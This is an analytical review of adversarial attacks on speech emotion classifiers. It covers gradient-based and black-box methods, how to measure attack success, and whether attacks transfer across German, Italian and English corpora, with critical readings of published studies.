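# Do adversarial attacks on speech emotion classifiers transfer across languages and datasets?

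## How speech emotion classifiers are attacked, and what "transfer" can mean

Speech emotion recognition (SER) systems label speech recordings with an emotion, such as happiness or disgust. Developers have proposed using them to sort calls in call centres, monitor drivers and track patients' mental health. Most recent systems are neural networks, and a small, calculated change to the input, often too small for a person to notice, can make a neural network give the wrong label. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Researchers have studied this weakness most closely in image classifiers.

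People who build or audit SER systems want to know whether such attacks work equally well on German, Italian and English speech, on men and women, and on recordings from different laboratories. They also want to know whether a recording altered to fool one classifier will fool another. These two questions are easy to confuse. An attacker can compute a new attack against each classifier or reuse an attack made for a different one, and success with the first method is very little evidence that the second will work.

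### From waveform to label

*A systematic evaluation of adversarial attacks against speech emotion recognition models* (Facchinetti, Simonetta and Ntalampiras, 2024) uses a fairly typical SER pipeline. It resamples each recording to 16,000 values per second, trims the silence at both ends and cuts the rest into three-second clips of 48,000 values, looping any clip that is too short. A window 368 values long (23 milliseconds) slides along each clip in steps of 184 values, and a Fourier transform gives the energy at each frequency inside each window. The pipeline then sums these energies into 128 Mel bands, which are narrow at low pitch and wide at high pitch to roughly match human hearing, and takes the logarithm of each sum. The result is a log-Mel spectrogram, a grid of 128 bands by 261 time steps, or 33,408 cells.

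Speech recognition systems start in much the same way. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, note that older systems added another transform to remove the correlation between neighbouring bands, and that neural networks have made this step unnecessary.

After standardising the cells, Facchinetti and colleagues feed the grid to a CNN-LSTM. Its convolutional layers detect local patterns in the spectrogram, and its LSTM layer, which processes sequences, combines these patterns both forwards and backwards in time. A final layer produces a score for each of five emotions. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the emotion with the highest probability becomes the label. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to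 the correct label.

An attacker can alter either the waveform or the spectrogram. Facchinetti and colleagues altered the spectrogram, which is simpler, but an arbitrarily altered spectrogram may not correspond exactly to any sound, because neighbouring windows overlap by half and so the cells constrain one another. Their attacks therefore test the network, but playing an altered recording into a telephone would take more work.

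The recordings come from a corpus, a collection of speech labelled by emotion. In an acted corpus, trained speakers say the same sentences in different emotions. In an elicited (or semi-natural) corpus, researchers try to provoke the emotion, such as with a frustrating task, and record the speech that results. A natural corpus holds unstaged speech, such as calls to a helpline, and listeners usually label it afterwards. Acted corpora are the most common, and the German, Italian and English ones in the 2024 comparison are all of this kind. Because the sentences are the same for every emotion, the words don't reveal which one is being expressed. But a classifier trained on a few actors in a quiet room may rely on cues specific to those actors or that room, and there is little reason to expect an attack that exploits those cues to work elsewhere.

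### What the attacker knows and how much may change

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how fast the loss rises as the value in each cell of the spectrogram increases. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the model's outputs or only a different model. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) divides black-box attacks into query-based and transfer-based attacks. In a query-based attack, the attacker probes the target repeatedly and refines the input. In a transfer-based attack, the attacker builds a surrogate model, runs a white-box attack on it, and tries the resulting input on the target.

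A "small" change needs a measure. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three in common use. Writing δ for the list of changes to the n cells:

- L0 is the number of cells that change at all.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²).
- L∞ is the largest change to any single cell.

A limit on L∞, usually written ε, is a budget that lets an attacker change every cell of the spectrogram at once, each by up to ε. If the attacker shifts every cell by 0.25, L∞ is 0.25, L2 is about 46 and L0 is 33,408. If the attacker shifts only one cell, by 10, L∞ and L2 are both 10 and L0 is 1. The first change is smaller under L∞, but the second is smaller under L2 and L0. The choice of measure can also affect how robust a model appears. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment* (2019) found that image networks behave differently under L0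 and L∞ attacks, so robustness to one kind of attack does not establish robustness to the other.

None of the three measures models perception, as Carlini and Wagner concede for images. They are probably even less trustworthy on spectrograms, where a louder neighbouring sound may mask a change that would be noticeable in silence.

### The attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, makes the whole change in one step:

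x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the spectrogram, y its correct label, J the loss and ∇ₓ J the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the sign of the gradient at each cell of the spectrogram, so each cell changes by ε in the direction that increases the loss.

The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each one:

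x₀ = x, and then xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₖ, y)))

The clip function moves any cell that is more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) use a version of projected gradient descent (PGD) that is essentially the same procedure started from random points inside the budget. They ran it from 100,000 such points on each of a handful of images, and the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjecture that no attack using gradients alone will do much better.

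Five further attacks appear in the 2024 comparison:

- DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treats the network as linear around the current input and takes the shortest L2 step to the nearest boundary between labels. Real boundaries bend, so the method recomputes the approximation at the new point and repeats until the label changes.
- The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), computes the derivative of every output with respect to every input cell and ranks the cells by how far they raise a chosen wrong label while lowering the others. It changes the top-ranked cells a few at a time until the label flips or the permitted number of cells runs out, which keeps L0 small.
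- The Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) minimises ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), where ‖δ‖ is the chosen measure of change and f falls to zero or below exactly when the model gives the label that the attacker wants. A search for the smallest constant c that still succeeds keeps the change small.
- The few-pixel attack selects a handful of cells, and new values for them, by differential evolution, a trial-and-error search that keeps whichever candidates most reduce the model's confidence in the correct label. It needs those confidence values but no gradients, and it may change the selected cells by a large amount.
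- The boundary attack starts from a heavily altered input that the model already mislabels and moves in partly random steps towards the original. It keeps only steps that leave the label wrong, so it needs nothing from the model except the label.

FGSM, BIM and PGD fix the size of the change and may fail. DeepFool, C&W and the boundary attack look for the smallest change that succeeds, with no cap on its size. They can bring almost any undefended classifier close to zero accuracy, so a near-zero figure means little unless the size of the change is also reported. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore measure robustness by the average length of the change relative to the length of the input. On their image classifiers, FGSM typically needed changes about five times as large as DeepFool's.

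Image researchers have since moved towards standard batteries of attacks. Cox and Bunzel describe one, AutoAttack, and explain that it is used because a model's apparent robustness can vary a good deal with the attack and the budget.

### Why small changes add up, and why they can carry over

It is not obvious that moving each cell by a quarter of a unit should matter. Goodfellow and colleagues explain it with a linear model, and the spectrogram above supplies the numbers. Suppose that a classifier is nothing more than a weighted sum of the 33,408 cells, where a positive score means "happy" and a negative one "disgusted". Every weight is 0.001 in size, some positive and some negative. Against a happy recording, FGSM with ε = 0.25 moves each cell in the direction that lowers the score. All the contributions add up, and the score falls by

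33,408 × 0.001 × 0.25 = 8.35.

Random noise of the same size moves each cell up or down by 0.25 on the toss of a coin. Most contributions cancel, and the typical movement of the score (one standard deviation) is only

√33,408 × 0.001 × 0.25 ≈ 0.046.

FGSM shifts the classifier's score about 183 times as far as noise with the same L0, L2 and L∞ norms. If the score is the log-odds of "happy" against "disgusted", FGSM divides those odds by about 4,200, while the noise typically changes them by less than 5%.

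Suppose a second classifier, which the attacker has never seen, also has weights of size 0.001, but their signs match those of the first classifier's weights in only 55% of the cells. The same perturbation then lowers the second classifier's score in 55% of the cells and raises it in 45%, for a net drop of 10% of 8.35, or 0.84. This is still about 18 times the typical effect of noise, even though the signs match only slightly more often than they would by chance.

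The transferred attack is also much weaker than the original. A 0.84 drop in the second classifier's score divides the odds of "happy" by about 2.3, which flips the label only if the classifier's confidence in "happy" was below roughly 70%. The attacker would need ten times the budget to regain the full 8.35 drop. At 50% agreement, the perturbation doesn't change the second classifier's score, and below 50% it makes that classifier more confident in the correct answer.

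In general, the shift is ε × n × m × (2a − 1), where m is the size of the target's weights and a is the share of signs that agree. Cox and Bunzel cite a 2018 analysis by Demontis and colleagues in which transfer depends on the size of the target's gradients, how well they align with the surrogate's gradients, and how variable the surrogate's loss is. The first two factors correspond to m and a.

Real networks are not linear, and researchers dispute how far the linear account holds. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks that are exactly linear within each of many regions of input space. If the linear account were exactly right, an input and its FGSM counterpart should lie in the same region. They did not, and the path between them crossed more region borders than a path in a random direction. Mądry and colleagues also found successful perturbations that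 pointed against the gradient at the original input. By contrast, Carlini and Wagner measured the wrong label's score along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version and found that it changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

These results are compatible, since a path with many small bends can still run roughly straight. But the example illustrates how coordinated changes accumulate, and it shouldn't be used to predict how far a CNN-LSTM's score will move.

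The 55% figure matters most for SER. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesise that different networks share weaknesses because they learn similar functions when trained on the same task. It is unclear whether recognising emotion in German and in Italian is the same task in this sense.

### Counting successes

Facchinetti and colleagues report accuracy under attack, which is the share of all test recordings that the model still labels correctly after the attack. The total includes recordings that the model already got wrong before the attack, which makes the attack look more effective. The attack success rate excludes these and measures how many of the recordings the model labelled correctly before the attack, as a share, it gets wrong afterwards.

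Accuracy under attack and attack success rate can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose classifier A labels 90 of 100 recordings correctly and an attack flips 45 of them, while classifier B labels 50 correctly and the attack flips 10. Assume the attack never turns a wrong label into a right one. Accuracy under attack is then 45% for A and 40% for B, so B looks less robust, yet the attack succeeded on half of the recordings A had labeled correctly and only a fifth of those B had. Because corpora differ in difficulty, comparing languages by accuracy under attack alone can mislead in the same way.

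Measuring transfer requires still more care in choosing the denominator. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images and photographed the prints. To find how many attacks this had undone, they counted only images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. A transfer experiment can likewise start from recordings that both models label correctly before the attack and that the surrogate mislabels after it. It also needs a control with random noise of equal size, because added noise alone may make the target model mislabel a recording.

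### Four questions under one word

Cox and Bunzel define transferability as the ability of adversarial examples made for one model to mislead other models with different architectures and training data. This definition is too broad for SER, and some comparisons between languages involve no transfer even under it.

One way to test an attack across languages is to re-run it on each language's model and see whether it succeeds every time. The attacker has the German model and computes perturbations for it, then has the Italian model and computes new perturbations for that, using the same method. In the linear example, if two models' weights agree in sign at exactly half the cells, each would lose 8.35 to an attack computed for it, but a perturbation computed for one would have no effect on the other. Models for different languages can therefore be equally vulnerable even if perturbations don't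 transfer between them at all. The main results of the 2024 comparison show whether re-run attacks succeed on every language.

One kind of transfer is between architectures trained on the same corpus. The speakers, microphones, sentences and labels stay the same, and only the design of the network changes. This favours transfer because both models have learned from the same regularities in the same recordings. Even so, transfer from model A to model B can differ from transfer from B to A. When Goodfellow and colleagues exchanged adversarial images between an ordinary network and a larger one trained on adversarial examples, the error rate was 19.6% in one direction and 40.9% in the other.

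Transfer can mean that an adversarial example made against one model also fools a model trained on a different corpus or language. A failure to transfer is then hard to explain, because the language, the room, the actors and the labels may all differ at once. Mismatched labels can even make the question ill-posed. If one corpus has a class for boredom where another has surprise, a bored recording has no correct answer in the model that lacks the class. The target model may also classify foreign speech poorly before any attack, so its accuracy on the clean recordings has to be known. Attackers benefit when classifiers for different languages are built on the same pre-trained speech model and so share most of their weights.

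Evidence from speech recognition gives some reason to take this kind of transfer seriously. One survey concluded that attacks almost never transfer between speech recognisers, but Chen and colleagues disagreed in a survey published at about the same time. They transferred adversarial examples from the DeepSpeech recogniser to commercial systems, including Microsoft's, without knowing those systems' design or training data. They attributed the earlier failures to perturbations that contained only weak traces of the phrase the attacker wanted the system to transcribe. An attack on an emotion classifier has an easier goal, since any wrong label out of about five will do. However, the speech recognition result does not isolate the effect of changing the language.

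One form of transfer is when a perturbation generator trained on one corpus works on another. A generator is a separate network that produces a perturbation for a recording in a single pass, without computing gradients once it is trained. It can tailor the perturbation to each new recording, unlike a universal perturbation, which is one fixed pattern added to every recording. The generator can be tested on new recordings with the same target classifier, or on new recordings and a new classifier together. Success in the first test shows that the generator works on unfamiliar speech, but only the second tests whether it also exploits a weakness that the two classifiers share.

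## The first attacks, on English and German corpora (2017 and 2018)

Gong and Poellabauer (2018), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*, attacked classifiers that judge how people speak rather than what they say, and they believed they were the first to do so. The preprint appeared in November 2017. They used only recordings from IEMOCAP, an English corpus of 10,039 utterances by five men and five women. One classifier distinguished angry speech from sad speech, another distinguished men from women, and a third identified which of four speakers was talking. The emotion task used 2,187 of the utterances and was limited to two emotions so that the classifier would perform well before the attack, because breaking a classifier that already performs badly reveals little.

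### Gradients through a waveform network

These classifiers took the raw waveform as input rather than a spectrogram. Gong and Poellabauer cut or padded each utterance to six seconds, or 96,000 values, and scaled the values to between 0 and 1. The network split the clip into 150 frames of 40 milliseconds and passed each frame through eight convolutional layers. Every step from waveform to label is differentiable, so backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, can also compute the gradient used in FGSM for each of the 96,000 values.

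In practice this failed on the network they most wanted to attack, a 2016 design they called WaveRNN. It feeds the frames to an LSTM layer, which processes them in order and updates a running state. The first frame can affect the label only through the 149 updates that follow it, so its gradient contains a product of 149 factors. If each factor were 0.9, a hundred updates would shrink the gradient about 38,000-fold. In a trained WaveRNN, the gradients for the first 60,000 values were close to zero, so FGSM had usable information only about the end of the clip.

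Gong and Poellabauer call this an inherent problem of recurrent networks, which carry a state from step to step. But their proof bounds each factor by the slope of the tanh function, which never exceeds 1, and omits the weights that multiply this slope. With large enough weights, gradients can grow instead of vanishing. Facchinetti and colleagues later ran gradient attacks directly on their CNN-LSTM.

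The 2017 workaround was a substitute network, WaveCNN, whose gradients reached the whole clip. It has the same first eight layers as WaveRNN but replaces the LSTM with six more convolutional layers. The two were about equally accurate on emotion, with 85% for WaveCNN and 84% for WaveRNN.

### From WaveCNN to WaveRNN

Gong and Poellabauer applied FGSM to WaveCNN twice in succession and tested both networks on the altered recordings. The WaveCNN figures below therefore come from a white-box attack and the WaveRNN figures from a transferred one. Each arrow goes from the error rate on clean recordings to the error rate on attacked ones.

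| Task | ε | Error from guessing | WaveCNN (attacked directly) | WaveRNN (transferred attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry or sad | 0.015 | 50% | 15% → 42.5% | 16% → 48% |
| Man or woman | 0.02 | 50% | 12% → 25% | 12% → 31% |
| Which of four speakers | 0.032 | 75% | 29% → 44% | 31% → 62% |

Facchinetti and colleagues repeat the emotion figures correctly in their summary but don't mention that the 48% is the transfer result. Gong and Poellabauer's 29% error for WaveCNN on the speaker task is doubtful, because they also give its clean accuracy as 73%, which would make the error 27%.

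The transferred attack did more damage than the direct one on all three tasks, although transferred attacks are normally weaker, and this one was too at small perturbation budgets (ε). The 5.5-point gap on emotion could be chance, given roughly 437 test recordings, but the 18-point gap on the speaker task could not. WaveCNN's error rose steadily with ε, while WaveRNN's stayed flat up to a threshold and then rose quickly.

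One explanation is that WaveRNN copes badly with any noise above a certain level. The experiment can't rule this out, because Gong and Poellabauer played white noise of equal size to human listeners but don't report testing it on the classifiers. The emotion results are also what one would expect if noise caused much of the error. A fully successful attack on a two-class model would produce 100% error and guessing would produce 50%, although Gong and Poellabauer treat 50% as the upper bound. At ε = 0.02 the emotion errors were 46.5% for WaveCNN and 51% for WaveRNN, and at ε = 0.08 they describe all the classifiers as still doing no better than guessing. A classifier that called every recording angry because of the noise would have about the same error. The experiment therefore shows that recordings altered to fool WaveCNN also increase WaveRNN's errors, but not that they do so more than plain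 noise would.

Gong and Poellabauer attribute the transfer to the front layers, which have the same design in both networks and probably learned similar filters. Both networks were also trained on the same corpus, and the experiment used no other corpus or language.

At ε = 0.02, the attack raised error rates to about 50% for emotion but only to 25% and 31% for gender, although error rates on clean recordings had been similar. Gong and Poellabauer conclude that accuracy on clean recordings does not predict vulnerability to attack. However, the emotion classifiers were trained on only about a fifth as many recordings, which may explain part of the difference.

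### Waveform or features

Gong and Poellabauer attacked the waveform instead of extracted features for two reasons. First, an attacker who alters features such as MFCCs (Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a compact summary of the spectrum) must then rebuild a sound from them, and such features hold too little information to do this well. In audio with 8,000 values per second, a frame of 160 to 320 values shrinks to between 13 and 39 numbers. Second, features depend non-linearly on the waveform, so the smallest successful change to the features may require a large change to the sound.

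Gong and Poellabauer tested the first point by converting recordings to MFCCs and back without attacking them. This alone distorted the recordings as much as a waveform perturbation with ε = 0.101, which is more than the 0.08 that reduced every classifier to guessing. Ten listeners then heard five attacked recordings and five rebuilt ones. They judged 100% of the attacked recordings and 6% of the rebuilt ones to be natural speech, and identified the speaker's gender correctly in 98% and 58% of cases, respectively. The listeners did not compare attacked recordings with the originals, so the test doesn't establish that the change was inaudible. Gong and Poellabauer say that it sounds like ordinary noise.

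That result came from one crude method of reconstruction, and later methods have done better. Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, altered spectrograms of music, turned them back into audio and fed it to a separate waveform network. The network's accuracy fell from 78.29% to 27.91%, though this drop includes any damage from the reconstruction itself. The speech recognition attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) rebuilds the sound with a neural vocoder, a network that generates a waveform from acoustic features. With the attack objective switched off, the word error rate was 6.6%, close to the rate on untouched speech. Lossy reconstruction is therefore a much weaker objection than it was in 2017, at least for speech recognition. The second objection still stands, because a small change in features can still produce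 a large change in sound, even with a better vocoder.

### Café noise on German and English recordings

Latif, Rana and Qadir (2018), in *Adversarial Machine Learning And Speech Emotion Recognition*, avoided using gradients. They argued that gradient attacks can't be applied directly to speech emotion recognition because there is no efficient way to compute a derivative through feature extraction. This is no longer a real obstacle for spectrograms, because the experiments in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) used a spectrogram pipeline that is differentiable from end to end. The argument is stronger for the features that Latif and colleagues used, the eGeMAPS set, which includes summary statistics of pitch, loudness and voice quality.

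Their attack adds recorded noise from a café, a meeting or a station. For each utterance, they estimated the existing background noise, gave the new noise the same mean and variance, multiplied it by ε and added it. Because this ε scales the noise level, it is not comparable with the ε in FGSM. At ε = 2, the highest setting, total noise power rises to about five times its original level, an increase of about 7 decibels.

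Latif and colleagues used neither the classifier's gradients nor its outputs to shape the noise. Their method is therefore better described as a test of robustness to background noise, although they call it the first black-box adversarial attack on SER. It involves no transfer because there is no surrogate model.

Both corpora had two classes, positive and negative. Without an attack, the classification error was 31.65% on the German corpus, FAU-AIBO, and 43.59% on IEMOCAP. Latif and colleagues report the errors under attack twice, first with the results of training with random noise and again with those of a cleaning network, and the two sets of figures differ.

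| Corpus and noise | Attacked, first report | After training with random noise | Attacked, second report | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAU-AIBO, café | 56.87% | 54.02% | 68.82% | 38.31% |
| FAU-AIBO, meeting | 52.58% | 49.24% | 62.58% | 36.02% |
| FAU-AIBO, station | 53.57% | 48.51% | 66.87% | 35.14% |
| IEMOCAP, café | 64.58% | 56.73% | 65.87% | 49.20% |
| IEMOCAP, meeting | 63.88% | 52.57% | 67.70% | 48.18% |
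| IEMOCAP, station | 66.87% | 60.87% | 69.87% | 46.24% |

Facchinetti and colleagues quote 56.87% and 66.87%, which are the highest figures for each corpus in the first report and come from different noises. For FAU-AIBO, the two reports' figures differ by 10 to 13 points on what appears to be the same attack, and Latif and colleagues do not explain the difference.

The errors also exceed 50%, which is odd. The clean figures weight both classes equally, so noise that masked every emotional cue should leave the error at 50%. An error of 67% on that measure would mean that the predictions were still related to the correct labels, but in reverse, which is hard to explain when the noise is unrelated to the label. Latif and colleagues may have switched to plain error, which counts every recording equally. On the unbalanced FAU-AIBO test set, a classifier that labels every recording negative has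 a plain error of 70%.

Latif and colleagues tested adversarial training by mixing noisy recordings into the training data in proportions from 10% to 100%. They report that the error fell significantly, but show this only as a curve, without figures. Facchinetti and colleagues put the recovery at about 10 percentage points, presumably by reading the curve. Training with random noise, which Latif and colleagues dismiss as barely helpful, recovered 3 to 5 points on FAU-AIBO and 6 to 11 on IEMOCAP.

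Their preferred defence is a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to remove the noise from the features while another learns to distinguish the cleaned features from originally clean ones. This brought the error to within 3 to 7 points of the clean level. But the cleaning network had trained on the same three noises, and Latif and colleagues acknowledge that both this defence and adversarial training require knowing the type of attack in advance.

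### Whether the two corpora allow a comparison of languages

FAU-AIBO is in German and IEMOCAP is in English, but the corpora differ in nearly everything else too, so a difference in results between them may not be due to language. IEMOCAP contains recordings of adult actors playing scenes in pairs. Schuller, Steidl and Batliner (2009) explain in *The INTERSPEECH 2009 Emotion Challenge* that FAU-AIBO contains recordings of 51 German children aged 10 to 13 giving orders to a robot dog. A hidden operator ran the dog through a fixed routine and sometimes made it disobey, to provoke a reaction.

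The two corpora use the same class names for different kinds of speech. In IEMOCAP, "negative" means anger and sadness. In FAU-AIBO, it covers angry, touchy, reprimanding and emphatic speech. Of the words that a majority of the five labellers put in one of those categories, 80% were emphatic. About 97% of the words in the positive class were neutral. The German classifier was therefore mostly separating emphatic from neutral speech, which is a different task from the English one.

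The two classifiers also performed differently on clean speech. The German classifier recognised 68.35% on average across the two classes, which is ordinary for this corpus. In *INTERSPEECH 2009 Emotion Challenge Revisited*, Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and colleagues (2024) tested 43 models from 15 years of research, and the best reached only 71.7% after tuning. The English classifier's 56.41% is barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also note that IEMOCAP has no standard division into training and test data. Even later attack research, such as *STAA-Net* (2024), compares IEMOCAP results from studies that divided the corpus differently.

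Even the ranking of the two corpora depends on how the loss is calculated. In the first report, the worst noise raised the error by 25 percentage points on FAU-AIBO and 23 on IEMOCAP, so the German classifier looks slightly more vulnerable. But relative to its original accuracy, the German classifier lost less than the English one, 37% against 41%. In the second report, the error rose by 37 and 26 points, and the German classifier looks much more vulnerable.

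Even within English, clean error differed widely between the two studies. On IEMOCAP with two classes, WaveRNN had a clean error of 16%, while the classifier of Latif and colleagues had 43.59%. That gap is more than twice the 12-point gap between the German and English classifiers. The choice of labels probably explains much of it. Anger tends to be loud and sadness quiet, so they are easy to tell apart, but Latif and colleagues put both in the negative class. They also tested on speakers not used in training, whereas Gong and Poellabauer describe only a percentage split.

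A fairer comparison was possible even then. *You Stupid Tin Box* (Batliner, Hacker and colleagues, 2004) describes German and English recordings made with the same robot, including one condition that was strictly parallel in the two languages. The English recordings come from 30 British children aged 4 to 14, according to *The PF_STAR children's speech corpus* (Batliner, Blomberg and colleagues, 2005). Researchers could restrict both corpora to the parallel condition and to children aged 10 to 13, apply one set of labels, and train and attack the same network on each. Besides language, the main remaining difference would be the room, since the German children spoke in classrooms and the British children in a studio.

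## Seven attacks on German, Italian and English classifiers

In 2024, Facchinetti and colleagues made a more controlled comparison of languages. They chose one acted corpus each in German, Italian and English, processed all three the same way, and trained a separate network of the same design on each. They then ran seven attacks anew on each model. The experiment does not test transfer, because they never gave the Italian or English model a clip altered to fool the German one.

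### The three corpora

The German corpus is EmoDB, described in *A database of German emotional speech* (Burkhardt, Paeschke and colleagues, 2005). Five female and five male actors spoke ten everyday sentences in six emotions and a neutral tone. They were recorded in an anechoic (echo-absorbing) chamber, which gave about 800 recordings. Burkhardt and colleagues played these to listeners and selected recordings for detailed phonetic labelling if more than 80% recognised the emotion and more than 60% found the speech natural. Public releases left out the recordings on which fewer than 80% of listeners agreed, until *EmoDB 2.0* (Burkhardt, Schrüfer and colleagues, 2025) added them. Facchinetti and colleagues report label counts for EmoDB that add up to only 535, so their German data presumably excluded these ambiguous recordings.

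EMOVO was the first corpus of emotional speech in Italian. Three women and three men each spoke 14 sentences in seven emotional states, which makes 588 recordings, or about an hour of speech. Listeners recognised the intended emotion 80% of the time.

RAVDESS contains recordings of twelve female and twelve male professional actors speaking North American English in eight emotional states. They performed every emotion except neutral at both normal and strong intensity. Facchinetti and colleagues say it has 7,356 speech recordings, but their label counts add up to 1,440. The larger number probably includes songs and video versions.

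The corpora have different emotion labels, and Facchinetti and colleagues kept five from each. They removed labels whose spectrograms overlapped heavily with those of other labels, and labels with far more or fewer recordings than the rest.

| | German (EmoDB) | Italian (EMOVO) | English (RAVDESS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 10 | 6 | 24 |
| Labels kept | boredom, disgust, happiness, neutral, sadness | disgust, fear, happiness, neutral, surprise | disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise |
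| Recordings kept | 339 | 420 | 960 |
| Clips after augmentation | 4,181 | 4,931 | 8,952 |
| Clips in the test set | 837 | 987 | 1,791 |

Only disgust and happiness appear in all three lists, so a transfer experiment across the three models could have used only clips with those two labels. Anger is missing from every list, although Petrushin's 1999 study of call-centre speech, which Facchinetti and colleagues cite, found it the easiest emotion to identify. The results therefore don't show whether an attacker could keep a classifier from detecting a caller's anger.

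### One design, trained three times

The corpora were too small to train a network well, so Facchinetti and colleagues made eight extra copies of each recording. They changed the speed of four copies to between 0.75 and 1.25 times the original, and raised or lowered the pitch of the other four by up to three semitones. They then cut everything into three-second clips and randomly assigned 64% of the clips to training, 16% to validation and 20% to testing.

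Many SER researchers test on speakers who are not in the training data. Facchinetti and colleagues split the data randomly instead, because the corpora have different numbers of actors. The same actor can therefore appear in both training and test data, and a recording can be in the training data while a copy of it at a different pitch is in the test data. This probably makes the pre-attack accuracies higher than they would be on new speakers.

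The input was a standardised log-Mel spectrogram. Standardising normally means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so all perturbation sizes below are in standard deviations. In a trial of eight ways to scale the values, a preliminary network averaged 64% accuracy over the three corpora with standardised spectrograms and 50% with raw ones. Another method would have worked better for German alone, but Facchinetti and colleagues wanted the same input for every language.

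They also compared seven CNN-LSTM designs. The best averaged 76% accuracy and the largest only 26%, little better than guessing among five labels. The chosen design cuts each spectrogram into nine slices of a third of a second. Three convolutional layers reduce each slice to 1,664 values before the LSTM layer. Enlarging the LSTM layer from 3 to 256 units in each direction raised accuracy by 6 points in German, 17 in Italian and 12 in English, although the test clips differed.

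The three final models share this layout but not their weights, and Facchinetti and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each corpus. The Italian model's learning rate, for instance, was a tenth of that used for the other two. Before any attack, the models correctly labelled 90.9% of the German clips, 87.2% of the Italian and 91.1% of the English. The paper's conclusion gives 89.5% for Italian, which is close to the result of an earlier tuning run but is not the accuracy of the attacked model.

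### Accuracy under attack

All seven attacks came from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library. They were untargeted, so any wrong label counted as a success. For most attacks, Facchinetti and colleagues tried several settings on each corpus and reported the one that left the lowest accuracy. The table gives the share of all test clips that each model still labelled correctly.

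| Attack | German | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| FGSM | 10.9% | 7.0% | 14.6% |
| BIM | 6.7% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| DeepFool | 6.1% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| JSMA | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| C&W | 6.9% | 8.5% | 6.0% |
| Few-pixel (at most ten cells) | 54.7% | 36.4% | 32.2% |
| Boundary | 4.5% | 7.6% | 20.4% |

The first five attacks are white-box, and they reduced every model's accuracy to far below the 20% expected from guessing among five equally common labels. JSMA did the most damage in all three languages. Facchinetti and colleagues had trained the models on clips with altered pitch and tempo. This can make a classifier more robust to ordinary variation, but it did not protect the models from these attacks.

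Accuracy under the white-box attacks averages 6.3% for German, 6.8% for Italian and 6.7% for English. The averages are close partly because FGSM was least effective on English, while three of the other four attacks were most effective on it. Without FGSM, the averages are about 5.3% for German, 6.7% for Italian and 4.7% for English.

### Why BIM, DeepFool and C&W stop at 5 to 9%

Facchinetti and colleagues ran BIM with five budgets, from ε = 0.25 to ε = 1.25. Accuracy was 6.7% in German, 7.6% in Italian and 5.9% in English at every budget. They call the lack of change peculiar and suggest that 100 iterations may have been too many.

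In German, the average loss rose from 23 at the smallest budget (ε = 0.25) to 33 at the largest. A loss of 23 means that the model gives the correct label a probability of about one in ten billion. The models were already extremely confident in wrong labels at the smallest budget, but a few percent of clips kept the right label at every budget.

A likely explanation is that the models had mislabelled most of these clips before the attack. DeepFool alters a clip to change whatever label the model currently gives it. If the German model labels a sad clip as boredom, DeepFool may well change the label to sadness. The clip then counts as correct under attack, even though the attack worked as designed. BIM and C&W would do the same if they started from the model's own label instead of the true one. The toolbox uses the model's label by default when the user supplies none.

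The numbers fit this explanation. Before the attacks, the models mislabelled 9.1% of German clips, 12.8% of Italian clips and 8.9% of English clips. After each of the three attacks, the share of clips labelled correctly was between 58% and 76% of the original error rate for that language. This share was always highest in Italian and lowest in English, the same order as the original error rates. If the explanation is right, the attacks succeeded on nearly every clip that the models had labelled correctly in all three languages, and the Italian model had more correct labels afterwards only because it had made more mistakes to begin with. Facchinetti and colleagues could check this with the attack success rate, but they don't report it.

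### How large the changes were

Facchinetti and colleagues measured the size of an attack by its mean perturbation, the average absolute change per cell across all test clips. The last column below shows their total computing time divided by the number of test clips, as a range over the three languages.

| Attack | German | Italian | English | Seconds per clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.070 | 0.436 | 0.198 | 0.002 |
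| BIM | 0.159 | 0.153 | 0.147 | 0.03 |
| DeepFool | 1.894 | 1.105 | 1.327 | 0.01 |
| JSMA | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.1–0.3 |
| C&W | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.027 | 5.1–5.5 |
| Few-pixel | 0.0006 | 0.0008 | 0.0009 | 1.1–1.7 |
| Boundary | 0.757 | 1.023 | 1.314 | 0.7–1.2 |

C&W took more than five seconds per three-second clip on a workstation with a Titan V graphics card, so it was too slow for live speech on that hardware. BIM was well over a hundred times faster and left the classifiers with similar accuracy, but it changed the cells three to five times as much.

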